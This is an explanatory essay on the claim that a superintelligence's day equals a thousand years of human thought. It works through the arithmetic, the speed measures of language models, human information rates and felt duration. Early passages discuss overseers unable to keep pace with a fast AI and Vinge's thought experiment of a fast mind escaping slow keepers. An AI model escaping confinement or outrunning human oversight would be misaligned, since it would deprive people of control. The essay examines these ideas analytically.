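# Comparing a superintelligence's thinking to years of human reflection

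## The comparison and the premises behind it

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. No such mind exists yet, and nearly everyone who writes about one imagines a machine. To convey how powerful it would be, writers often convert its running time into human time. In one common version, a day of its thought equals a thousand years of ours. The comparison is appealing because few people have any sense of what a greater mind would be like, but most can picture a clever person with a thousand years to do nothing but think.

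The comparison comes up most often in debates about catastrophic risk, the danger that AI will harm a whole society or the human species. Plans for keeping a powerful machine safe usually rely on people to watch it and check its work, and on a committee to decide whether to switch it off, all at human speed. If the machine does a century's worth of thinking during the committee's one-hour meeting, the members may be unable to foresee what the machine will do, check what it has already done, or respond in time.

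In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter considers what outsiders would see if a whole society of software minds sped up in this way. For a while, the outsiders could record the society and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later, their recording equipment would be too slow. Hutter doubts that they would eventually still associate what they saw with intelligence.

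Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, use the comparison in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They hold that machines running on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a human. They add that far smaller advantages in technology and planning have let some groups of humans, such as the Spanish conquistadors, dominate others.

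### Converting clock time into human time

The sum behind all this is one multiplication:

subjective time = speed-up factor × wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock outside the machine. The speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human the machine thinks. Multiplying the two gives subjective time, though the term does not imply that the machine feels time pass.

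If a machine thinks a million times as fast as a human, it gets through a subjective year in about 32 seconds, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds. In an eight-hour day, or 28,800 seconds, it gets through 28.8 billion subjective seconds, which is about 913 years.

| Speed-up factor | Clock time per subjective year | A one-hour meeting | An eight-hour day, in calendar years | An eight-hour day, in working years of 2,000 hours |
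|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 days | 4.2 days | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 1.1 years | 9.1 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 114 years | 913 | 4,000 |

The last two columns describe the same amount of clock time but differ by a factor of more than four, because a calendar year has 8,766 hours and a full-time job takes up about 2,000 of them.

The best-known statement of the comparison is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain close enough to think as that brain does. He writes that an emulation running a million times faster than a human brain could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. The estimate is about right in calendar years, since an eight-hour day at that speed holds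 913 of them. It is far too low in working years, because the emulation would complete a thousand of those in two hours.

His other figures suggest that he was counting calendar years throughout. At a factor of 10,000, his emulation writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equal 40,000 human hours. That is 4.6 calendar years, roughly the length of a doctorate, or twenty working years, which is enough for several. Yudkowsky also counts calendar years in a 2008 book chapter (reposted at spkurdyumov.ru), where he converts a week at a millionfold speed-up to 19,500 years; the formula gives about 19,200.

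Calendar years are the fair unit for an emulation that keeps human habits, as Bostrom's does. While a friend's teacup falls to the carpet, his emulation orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap. He has the fall last several hours, but a cup dropped from one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which at 10,000 times human speed would seem like an hour and a quarter. Working years are the better unit for a machine that never rests, and by that measure "a thousand years in a day" understates its thinking by a factor of four.

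The formula yields years of one person's work, although "a millennium of intellectual work" sounds like all the scholarship from the eleventh century to the present. Four thousand working years is what an institute with a thousand staff completes in four years. That is a great deal for one day, but far less than the history of science.

### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of a machine that outthinks its makers is older than the practice of expressing its lead in years of human thought. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion"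 that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition, but the blogger jefftk (2026) gives it in full in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

That definition doesn't mention speed, though Good did expect the machine to be fast. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he guesses that computers will send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does. He doubts that this will be enough, and in the same sentence he judges that an ultraintelligent machine will probably also need to be "ultraparallel", doing a vast number of things at once. The factor of a million was therefore in use by 1965.

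The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their home with a limited data link to keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way to escape. The keepers are at a serious disadvantage, because five of the prisoner's years last less than three minutes for them. If a keeper takes ten seconds to type a reply, the prisoner waits almost four months.

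Vinge called this kind of mind, a human-level one run faster, "weak superhumanity". He wrote that it would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of subjective years if it runs a million times faster. Later in the same essay, while discussing immortality, he says that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which at the same speed would pass in days of outside time. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but on either one the fast mind runs out of new things to think.

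Vinge used the term "strong superhumanity" for a mind better than a human one in kind. He admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like, but he was sure that it mattered more than the weak kind, which is only faster. Although he had written one of the most vivid descriptions of a fast mind, he complained that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to rest on the weak model. He thought the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong one.

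Three years later Yudkowsky made speed the main thing. His argument starts from the observation that computing speed doubled about every two years, a version of what engineers call Moore's law. Those doublings took human researchers two years of work each. Now let AIs of human ability take over the research, running on the very computers they are improving. Each doubling still costs two years of work, but these are now subjective years. The first doubling takes two years by the clock. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up to a finite sum:

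2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into four years. Twenty doublings make the machines about a million times faster, and on this schedule they complete the twentieth about two minutes before the four years are up, after forty subjective years of work. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the doublings well short of infinity. He also thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave machines a lot of room to become faster than brains.

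In a message to the Extropians mailing list in November 1996, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that no enhanced smartness was necessary to outrun any task, however it scaled, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law." The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed to give a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. Both objections were good. The first is about whether speed can replace ability, and the second is about whether research speeds up in step with the researcher. It will not if each doubling is harder than the last or if the work has to wait for a factory. Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from hardware trends, as Chalmers notes, and marked the essay that contained it "obsolete".

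Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence. He does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence, and he thinks either could explode without the other. He then combines them in an example where each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After twenty generations, the machines are about a million times faster and, if such a figure means anything, 6.7 times more intelligent. Converting their thinking into human years counts the gain in speed but not the gain in intelligence. Some critics deny that the second figure means anything. The essayist Mike Brock argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

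Bostrom's book sorts the possibilities into three forms, which now serve as the standard vocabulary. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, with its companion entries *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*, gives the definitions:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. This is Vinge's weak superhumanity under another name.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, organised so that the whole vastly outperforms any existing mind or group across many general domains.
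- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It is close to what Vinge meant by strong superhumanity.

Only speed superintelligence converts naturally into years of human reflection. A collective's work can be counted in person-years, but a thousand people working for a year and one person working for a thousand years are different resources even though both total a thousand person-years. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates this with the task of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. According to the guide, it is not obvious what multiplying quality by a factor would involve.

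Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time build the others. If he is right, a fast human-level mind could spend some of its centuries designing a better mind. Defenders of the comparison can use this argument to answer critics who object that speed is not intelligence, but it assumes that a human-level mind would succeed at the design.

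The literature was speculative for most of its history but has become much less so. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that jefftk cites, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and automated research to then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Patel's forecast repeats the old comparison, with a whole field's output in place of one person's reflection.

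### The comparison as an argument

Someone who calls a machine's day equal to a thousand human years usually means more than the multiplication. The multiplication says how long the machine has been running, in human units. The intended conclusion concerns what it can do. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

1. One number says how much faster the machine thinks than a human does.
2. Longer thinking goes on improving the result.
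3. Enough time makes up for a lesser mind, so that nothing is lost by converting a better mind into human years.
4. Thought is what the problem lacks.
5. The human time a piece of work would take measures the ability of whoever does it.

Therefore, a superintelligence working on a problem for a day can do what human reflection could do in the stated number of years, and that number measures its ability.

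Some uses of the comparison don't need all five premises. Vinge's prisoner is human in everything but speed, so the story doesn't need premise 3. It needs premise 4 because it assumes that a person with little access to the outside could find a way out by thinking hard enough. Premise 5 is needed only when someone treats the number of years as a score, such as by saying that one system is "a thousand years ahead" and another only ten.

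The premises can fail separately. Some failures would mean that the comparison overstates how formidable a superintelligence would be, and others would mean that it understates this. This is the main reason to examine the premises one at a time, since a reader who finds a flaw may assume that the comparison overstates the case when that flaw implies the opposite.

Two of the failures make the comparison overstate what a superintelligence could do. Suppose that longer thinking stops helping (premise 2), and that a thinker learns all it can about a problem in the first fifty years. Then a day at a factor of a million contains 863 years of thought that add nothing, and a machine a tenth as fast would do just as well. Or suppose that solving the problem takes something besides thought (premise 4). A biologist who has to wait six weeks for a culture to grow gains little from thinking a million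 times faster; the wait becomes 115,000 subjective years. How much this matters depends on how much a good mind can work out from very little data. Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message" is about this question, and in it fast thinkers figure out their slow keepers' world from a few small pieces of it.

When premise 3 fails, the comparison understates a superintelligence. If a better mind can reach results that no amount of ordinary human reflection would reach, then any figure in human years is too low, however large. Vinge's example was a dog's mind run at very high speed, which he doubted would reach any human insight in a thousand years. The understatement is clearest for Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which need not be faster than a person. If it isn't, its speed-up factor is one, and the formula equates a day of its thought with a day of ours. For a machine that is fast but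 in some respect worse than a person, converting its running time into human years overstates what it can do.

The remaining two premises can make the comparison overstate or understate what a machine can do. If the machine takes some kinds of mental step a million times faster than a brain and others only ten times faster (so that premise 1 is false), the error depends on which number the person describing it picks. People who want to impress tend to pick the larger one, which overstates the machine's speed on any task where the slow steps hold up the rest. A speed factor for one machine also leaves out copies. Ten thousand machines, each running 100 times faster than a brain, may together do far more work than the factor of 100 suggests, at least where the work can be divided.

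As for premise 5, human time can overstate ability, as an ordinary laptop shows. A person might need five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. A computer that does a billion such multiplications a second does about 9,500 years of human work in that second, but no one considers it a superintelligence. Human time can also understate ability when the whole difficulty of the work is having the idea. Once someone has the idea for a short proof, a competent mathematician may need only an afternoon to write it out, but that afternoon doesn't reflect the ability needed to find an idea that everyone else had missed for a century.

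## What it means for a machine to think faster

When Good guessed that computers would be a million times faster than brains, he was comparing the pulses in one with the pulses in the other. That is a comparison of parts, and a machine with parts a million times faster than neurons won't necessarily finish anything a million times sooner. Whether one number can say how much faster a machine thinks (premise 1) depends on what "faster" means. The word has at least five meanings in this debate:

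- Clock rate is how often the basic parts act, such as the ticks of a processor's clock or the firings of a neuron.
- Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that each depend on the one before.
- Throughput is how much work a system completes per second, counting everything it does in parallel.
- Task time is how long a system takes to finish a given piece of work.
- Felt duration is how long a stretch of experience seems to the one who has it.

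If premise 1 were true, the ratio of machine speed to human speed would be roughly the same in every sense of "faster" that allows a ratio. For an ordinary language model, the ratio ranges from one to a billion, depending on the sense.

### From clock ticks to words

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) criticises a calculation people often use to show that AI already thinks vastly faster than we do. The GPUs that run most AI (chips that do many calculations at once) tick about a billion times a second, while neurons fire between one and a hundred times a second. Dividing the GPU's rate by the neuron's gives a ratio between ten million and a billion.

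Erdil's objection is that almost nothing useful happens in one tick. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of one. For each token, the model passes numbers through a stack of about a hundred layers, and each layer multiplies large grids of numbers, or matrices. A layer can't start until the layer below it has finished, and the model can't start a token until it has chosen the previous one. The delays therefore add up:

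1. One tick lasts about a nanosecond. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, reading from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350.
2. With these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, which is over 6,000 ticks.
3. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds or so.
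4. A hundred layers with two multiplications each make 200 multiplications in sequence.

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

Erdil equates 50 tokens a second with perhaps 20 words a second, and estimates that a person typing quickly writes about one, so the model is 20 times as fast as a person. The GPU's clock runs 14 million times as fast as a neuron can fire, but the GPU also needs far more cycles per word. It goes through about 70 million cycles for each word it produces, while a neuron fires at most a hundred times as a person types one. That is 700,000 times as many cycles per word, which reduces the GPU's speed advantage to a factor of 20.

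Throughput gives a different answer, because the GPU can work on many requests during the same 20 milliseconds. Erdil puts the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, roughly what one H100, a newer Nvidia GPU, can do. By that estimate, one H100 is about equal to one brain, and ten thousand are about equal to ten thousand brains, although a brain uses 20 watts and an H100 uses 700. A commenter on Erdil's post objects that the figure estimates the computation needed to simulate a brain, and that a process that needs less computation might produce the same thoughts. If so, one H100 could do the thinking of more than one brain, but nobody knows how many.

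Task time varies most, since it depends on the task. Erdil notes that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Another commenter calculates that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, easily a hundred times what an average programmer writes. A third points out that no language model of the time could take some seed money and found a successful company, so there was no speed ratio for that task.

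| Sense of "faster" | Language model on GPUs, 2024 | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 1 billion ticks a second | 1 to 100 firings a second | 10 million to 1 billion |
| Serial speed | 20 words a second | 1 word a second | 20 |
| Throughput, one GPU | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 1 |
| Throughput, 10,000 GPUs | 10¹⁹ operations a second | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10,000 |
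| Task time, routine code | 18,000 lines an hour | at most 180 lines an hour | 100 or more |
| Task time, founding a company | never finishes | years | none |
| Felt duration | unknown, if it has any | as it seems | none |

The same eight-hour day equals anywhere from eight hours to about 900,000 years of subjective time, depending on which of these ratios is used in the formula. The ratio for serial speed gives a little under a week.

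### Better thinking takes longer

Erdil gives another reason not to trust a single measure of speed. A model with more layers usually gives better answers, but each layer adds a step that has to wait for the one before. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, generated each token with less delay. Erdil would still say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" on hard tasks, because it makes progress on them. A program that picks tokens at random can run very fast without producing anything meaningful. A machine's serial speed therefore means little unless we know how good each step is.

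One commenter replied that thinking speed is still meaningful if we define it relative to a class of tasks. We can compare how long a human and a machine take on tasks both can do, and the natural ones to choose are the hardest. By that standard, the commenter put the language models of 2024 at ten to a hundred times human speed. Erdil answered that the same reasoning makes a calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. The commenter accepted this, and the claim is not absurd if it is only about arithmetic. But this definition is inconsistent with premise 1, because every class of tasks now has its own speed-up factor. It also provides no factor for problems that humans have never solved, which are the ones people most want a superintelligence for.

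The factor for a single task can also start below one. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only if given vastly more time to think. Matching the world champion at normal speed took a supercomputer, IBM's Deep Blue.

Other commenters accepted the arithmetic but thought it applied mainly to the chips of the time. An engineer who works on AI chips said that a GPU reuses the same roughly half a million multipliers for every connection in the network, while a brain has a separate synapse for each. Building a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion connections would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one GPU, but the engineer estimated that the hardware could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with as many connections as a brain would cover about two square kilometres.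 Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so such a chip could not run a million times faster than neurons.

The engineer would spread the work over thousands of smaller chips connected by optical links. By the engineer's figures, speeding up a human reaction a millionfold this way would need clock speeds of 6 to 10 gigahertz. Another commenter says silicon starts to run into physical limits at about 5 gigahertz. A millionfold increase in serial speed is therefore near that design's limit, but this is still much better than Erdil's figure of 20 would suggest. The engineer doubts that anyone would build it, because slower machines shared among many users earn more from the same silicon and power.

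A broader argument for faster machines concerns heat. By one commenter's estimate, a modern processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about a hundredth of a watt. Engineers usually turn extra power into extra speed, so this 100,000-fold gap suggests that if they learned to run the brain's computations in silicon, they could run them much faster than the brain does. The argument relies heavily on that condition, but it doesn't depend on how today's language models work.

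### How fast the machines have become

Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second largely reflects what was economical to sell. The 100 microseconds in his calculation is the time for a multiplication that keeps the chip busy. If an operator were willing to leave most of the chip's capacity unused, and each step took only the 4.5-microsecond minimum, 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second.

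The remaining obstacle is moving the data. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that a system running on GPUs has to keep moving the model's weights (the numbers set by training) between off-chip memory and the chip as it writes. Her employer, Cerebras, builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights on them. The programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog that Cerebras ran the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 450 tokens a second in August 2024 and at 2,000 by October.

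The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks there is a long way to go. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, he starts from a Cerebras test in which a Llama model wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, at about 1,500 tokens a second. He then lists ways to cut the delay:

- Engineers could run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, or build the finished model's weights permanently into the circuits.
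- They could shrink the model, merge several of its layers into one, or let it stop early on easy steps.
- They could train it to reason in fewer and denser tokens, or to skip written reasoning and do the same work in a few passes through the network.
- They could give it a programming language designed for machines, with a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes only a handful of tokens.
- While the machine waits for a user's answer, it could prepare responses to the likeliest ones.

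With all of these combined, Gwern wouldn't be surprised if the task took 10 milliseconds, which would be a 150-fold speedup. Even if the whole speedup counted as serial speed, the model would write about 90,000 times as fast as Erdil's typist, still well short of a million.

Much of the speedup wouldn't count as extra subjective time, however, because it would come from taking fewer steps rather than from circuits that run each step faster. A denser vocabulary or shorter reasoning, for example, reduces the number of steps. Suppose two machines run at the same serial speed, and one solves a problem in a tenth of the steps. By the formula for subjective time, that machine oddly does only a tenth of the thinking, although it is plainly more capable.

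Machines in 2026 have covered part of the distance. The last column of this table uses Erdil's conversion from tokens to words.

| Model | Date | Tokens per second | Ratio to a person typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's typical model on GPUs | 2024 | 50 | 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | over 1,200 | over 480 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | February 2026 | 17,000 | 6,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | August 2026 | up to 750 | up to 300 |

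The figures fit the trade-off that Erdil described. The startup Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second by building a small model from 2024 into a chip, with its weights rounded to a few bits each. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a cut-down version of a larger OpenAI model. When Willison asked both OpenAI models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the larger one took much longer but drew a pelican, while Spark drew something like a duck merged with the bicycle frame.

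GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was OpenAI's most capable model when the company announced its fast version. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says this version runs up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. Some capability may still have been traded for speed when the model was designed. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary from before the launch, speculates that OpenAI shaped the model around the memory limits of Cerebras chips and gave up some raw intelligence to do it. In October 2026, OpenAI also offered a fast mode for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. According to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026), this mode runs on ordinary Nvidia GPUs and writes up to eight times as fast as the standard version.

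At 300 times a typist's pace, a model writes in an eight-hour day what would take the typist 2,400 hours, a little over one working year. That is a more defensible figure for a leading model's day in 2026 than a thousand years, though it measures only how fast the model produces words.

Finished work comes more slowly than the words do. Er reports that Ultrafast mode completed a set of realistic office tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, with no loss of quality. If the tokens really came 14 times as fast, a small remainder explains the gap. Suppose that 11.5% of the original time went on things other than writing tokens, such as waiting for a program to run. The rest shrinks to a fourteenth:

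0.115 + 0.885 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.178, and 1 ÷ 0.178 ≈ 5.6

On those assumptions, a model that wrote infinitely fast would finish the same tasks less than nine times faster. Amdahl's law describes this limit, which is much tighter for work that has to wait for laboratory experiments.

Cerebras also timed GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions that usually require PhD-level knowledge of the subject. Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Sol generates tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5 but finished the exam only seven times as fast. If it took the questions one at a time, it spent an average of 16 seconds on each. A specialist who needed ten minutes per question would take about 37 times as long, although no specialist could answer all of them.

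A newer model can also finish sooner by working better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of completing tasks on a computer. GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

Gwern adds that when two parties compete, the size of a speed advantage is a poor guide to its value. A trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. A robot hand that sees your fingers move can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by choosing just after you do. In such contests, being slightly faster may be enough, and being a million times faster may add little.

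### The slow human

Calculating a speed-up factor also requires a human speed to divide by. In the best-known attempt to measure one, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their measure counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains it as the amount of uncertainty about the outcome that a person can remove each second. A skilled typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or two words a second. Zheng and Meister allow five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

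2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Finger speed isn't the only limit, since typists slow down sharply when the letters are random. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits a second with almost no movement. Memorising the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds works out to about 18 bits a second.

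The same survey gives higher rates for some activities: 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and places the serial stage of human thought in the tens of bits per second. At roughly four characters per token and one bit per character, GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens a second are about 3,000 bits a second. That is about 300 times the rate of a person thinking at 10 bits a second, or 75 times the rate of one thinking at 40.

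A deeper problem with using this rate as the speed of thought is that the brain does far more than its output shows. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten, the same rate they estimate for a whole person. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher, but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

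Even for conscious tasks, the measure captures the rate of decisions, and most reflection happens before a decision is made. A chess player who thinks for half an hour and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits in 1,800 seconds, or about 0.003 bits a second. That is less than a thousandth of the typist's rate, but it doesn't mean the player was hardly thinking.

### Counting the steps of a thought

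Reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer, look like a better measure, because they record at least some of the work between question and answer. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types, ranging from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's response time depends more on the hardware than on the difficulty of the problem. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same was true across types of problem, with arithmetic taking the least time and fewest tokens and the grid puzzles the most of both. The abstract of the preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large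 reasoning models and humans*, reports the same pattern in four domains.

The pattern has held up in at least one other kind of reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examines problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts. Longer questions take people longer, so the study controlled for length. The number of tokens still tracked human response times.

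The correlation between the tokens a model uses and the time people take doesn't establish a fixed number of tokens per second of human thought. It would be just as strong if, whenever a problem took people twice as long, it took the model ten times as many tokens. The speed-up factor would then shrink as the problems got harder.

The number of tokens also depends on the model's settings. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two OpenAI models with different reasoning budgets, and the match with people stayed about the same. It describes token count as a coarse proxy for computation, since models can do more or less work inside each token. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the original study's correlation doesn't show that people and models find problems hard for the same reasons.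 This objection matters less for comparing speeds, because we can still calculate the ratio of two running times when the processes are quite different.

A more practical worry is that tokens are an incomplete record of a model's thinking. De Varda notes that the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, which suggests that the real computation happens elsewhere in the network. Token counts miss that computation, and they would miss more of it if engineers trained models to skip written reasoning, as Gwern suggests. Anyone who measured subjective time in tokens would then conclude that a model had thought for less time, even though it had learned to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

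### Why a million copies are not one fast mind

Throughput is the easiest kind of speed to increase, since an operator can run more copies. Whether that helps depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. A proof might have a thousand steps, each of which takes one person a day and builds on the step before it. A million copies of that person would still need a thousand days, because only one could work at a time. One mind that was a million times faster would finish in about 86 seconds.

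If a million unrelated problems would each take one copy a day, the copies can finish them all in one day. The fast mind can too, by working through them one at a time. So in pure thinking, the fast mind can do everything the copies can in the same time, as well as some things they can't.

Hutter makes a similar distinction for his society of software minds. If extra computing power goes into adding minds, no individual becomes faster or more intelligent. The society may still produce more inventions per year, and one might regard it as a single larger organism, as people sometimes do with ant colonies. Hutter doubts that these gains continue without limit, and sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

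Zheng and Meister point out that human senses process thousands of things in parallel, while conscious thought follows one line at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. A machine can run copies of itself to examine different lines of play at the same time, but each copy still has to work through its line in order.

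Operators have to trade one kind of speed for the other. A commenter on Erdil's post imagines two million H100 GPUs, with 43 matching one human, running about 46,500 workers at human speed. On the commenter's rough figures, the same GPUs could instead run 74 workers who think 125 times as fast, with the combined output of about 9,300 human-speed workers. The faster workers would do about a fifth as much work in total. Customers have paid a similar premium for speed. Willison notes that in February 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran about 2.5 times as fast. The same money would have bought six copies at normal speed, a better deal for any work that can be split six ways.

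Picking the wrong measure of speed can produce a very large error. For Erdil's model, the clock ratio overstates serial speed by a factor of at least 500,000. Serial speed is the right measure for a long chain of reasoning, which is what "years of reflection" suggests, while throughput is the right measure for surveying a field or trying many approaches to a problem.

### Felt duration

None of these ratios shows whether time passes for the machine as it does for us. Hutter imagines extra computing power speeding up an entire virtual world, including the minds in it. The inhabitants' thoughts and clocks would speed up together, so they would notice no change unless they looked out at the real world, where everything would appear to slow down. The people outside would seem slower, but no less intelligent.

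If the mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it notices the difference, because less information reaches it per hour of its own time and it has longer to think about each piece. Hutter expects its decisions to be better reasoned but, hour for hour, less well informed.

These effects come from the ratio between the speeds of two processes, and neither process has to involve experience. A camera that takes a thousand pictures a second records a cup's 0.45-second fall in 450 frames, but presumably the fall doesn't feel long to the camera.

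In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky link subjective time to the speed at which a mind computes. If a brain emulation could have experiences and ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would experience about 17 minutes in one second of clock time. They distinguish this from misjudging how much time has passed. A stimulant may make an hour seem longer, but they doubt that it does much to speed up the brain's basic computations. They also propose that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. If so, a one-second delay in relieving pain would be worse for a fast mind than for a human.

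The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes that proposal in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He argues that no known account of what felt duration consists in makes it plausible that a pain is worse if it feels longer, although the idea seems natural. On some accounts, felt duration doesn't matter in itself. If he is right, we can't use a fast mind's speed-up factor to work out how much suffering or enjoyment it experiences, even if we are sure that it is conscious.

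That dispute matters for how we should treat such a machine, but it has little bearing on what the machine can do. Someone who warns that a machine will get through a century of thinking during a one-hour meeting only needs to claim that it will do a century's worth of work. However long that century feels to the machine, if it feels like anything, the machine will have examined just as many plans and the committee will be just as far behind.

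## Whether longer thinking keeps improving the result

A machine that has thought for a subjective century is a hundred years ahead of the committee only if it was still making progress at the end. If premise 2 is true, it would still be making progress, because a single mind gets better results the longer it thinks, even if the mind itself doesn't change.

### Games with a best move

For some problems, longer thinking eventually stops improving the result. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. A player who has learned a perfect strategy, one that never loses, can't play any better, so running that player a million times faster only produces the same moves sooner.

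Chess has a perfect strategy too, at least on paper. The player lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. Working backwards from the finished games, the player then marks each position with the best result that the side to move can force. Programmers call this minimax search, and the sheer number of positions defeats it. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as long. A player who searches this way and thinks a million times longer gains fewer than four moves of foresight, counting each side's moves separately:

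35ⁿ = 1,000,000, so n = log 1,000,000 ÷ log 35 ≈ 3.9

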